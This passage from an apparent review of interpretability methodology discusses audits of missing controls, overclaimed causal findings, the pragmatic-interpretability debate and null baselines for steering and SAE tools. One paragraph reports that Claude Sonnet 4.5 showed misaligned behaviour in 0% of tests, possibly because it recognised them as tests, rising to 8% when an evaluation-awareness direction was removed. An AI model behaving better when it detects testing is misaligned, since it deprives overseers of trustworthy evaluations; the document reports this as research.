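Sterling and colleagues counted missing controls in 662 papers that used chemical probes. Interpretability seems to have no comparable count. Goyal and Daumé's review of 12 steering papers, described earlier, covered tests for side effects but not control directions.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) audited how five papers reported their methods for evaluating SAEs by ablation. It notes that all such audits, including the one in biology, can only check what a paper reports, so they miss any control that the researchers ran but left out. It also credits the two groups whose results it re-examined with releasing the material that made the re-examination possible.

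*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a larger audit, which compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. For 100 of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support. One example would be reporting a linear probe's success as evidence that the network uses the information. The paper calls the audit a pilot study and warns against citing it as evidence that findings are untrustworthy, because it didn't test whether the claims were true or what their authors meant.

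Inconsistent methods also make it hard to combine results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time, and where experts turn good practice into guidelines. Luo and colleagues fixed their tests and thresholds before seeing the results and kept every failed run on record, a practice that such guidelines might include.

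### Whether success on a task is enough

Some researchers think the field should worry less about proving mechanisms and more about whether its tools work. Neel Nanda's interpretability team took this position in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and expect to reflect the real goal. A companion post from Google DeepMind adds that researchers can have a significant impact without a near-complete understanding of a model.

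*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the position, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown misaligned behaviour in 0% of tests, possibly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to 8%. The developers learned something important about their test without needing a full account of how the model represents being tested.

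The pragmatists have a strong argument from medicine, where doctors can use a drug whose target nobody knows if trials show that it helps patients. A practical task can also be a harder test than many of the scores interpretability researchers have invented for their own methods, because the tool has to compete with simpler alternatives, such as asking the model a question.

But drug trials have placebo groups, and tests of interpretability tools need a similar control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also aims to judge explanations by their usefulness, but argues that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false discoveries if it has no null and no estimate of uncertainty. Suppose an auditor finds a model's hidden behaviour in 40% of cases without a tool and 60% with one that lists the model's active SAE features. If the auditor also succeeds in 58% of cases when the tool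 attaches its labels to the wrong features, nearly all the benefit came from something other than correct labels, perhaps from having more ideas to try. The 8% result needs a control too. To attribute the rise to awareness of testing, a researcher has to know how much equally disruptive control directions raise the rate.

The paper suggests creating such nulls by shuffling labels, randomly rotating the activations at the layer under study, or resetting one block of the network to random weights. Several of these take no more than one extra run. The paper exempts studies of what human users understand and exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

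A null doesn't solve every problem with a proxy task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* argues that the pragmatic position gives researchers no adequate way to notice when a proxy stops reflecting the goal. In a clear example from Raj's experiments, steering worked on two-choice questions about hallucination (invented information), but the effect didn't carry over to free answers. A language model rated hallucination in those answers at 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4 without steering, and at about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The effect did carry over for sycophancy, with ratings of 1.35 for steering away, 2.29 for no steering and 2.77 for steering towards. Nobody had checked these ratings against human judgements, which matters because the automatic judge that Luo and colleagues used for a similar purpose failed its comparison with human raters.

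Limiting the loss on one set of benchmarks did not protect other abilities either. When the permitted loss on Raj's three benchmarks was 3 percentage points, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among the three, fell by 10 points on average. The results varied a lot, and only 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a clear fall, but a developer who relied on the original benchmarks would have missed the decline.

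Other critics object to the pragmatic position as a research strategy. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the practical use of the most important breakthroughs, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict theirs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges that the approach is appealing when time seems short, but calls it "quietly broken". This dispute is about which research will prove useful. It doesn't affect the case for controls, since a reverse-engineered circuit and a steering vector that improves a benchmark can both be false discoveries.
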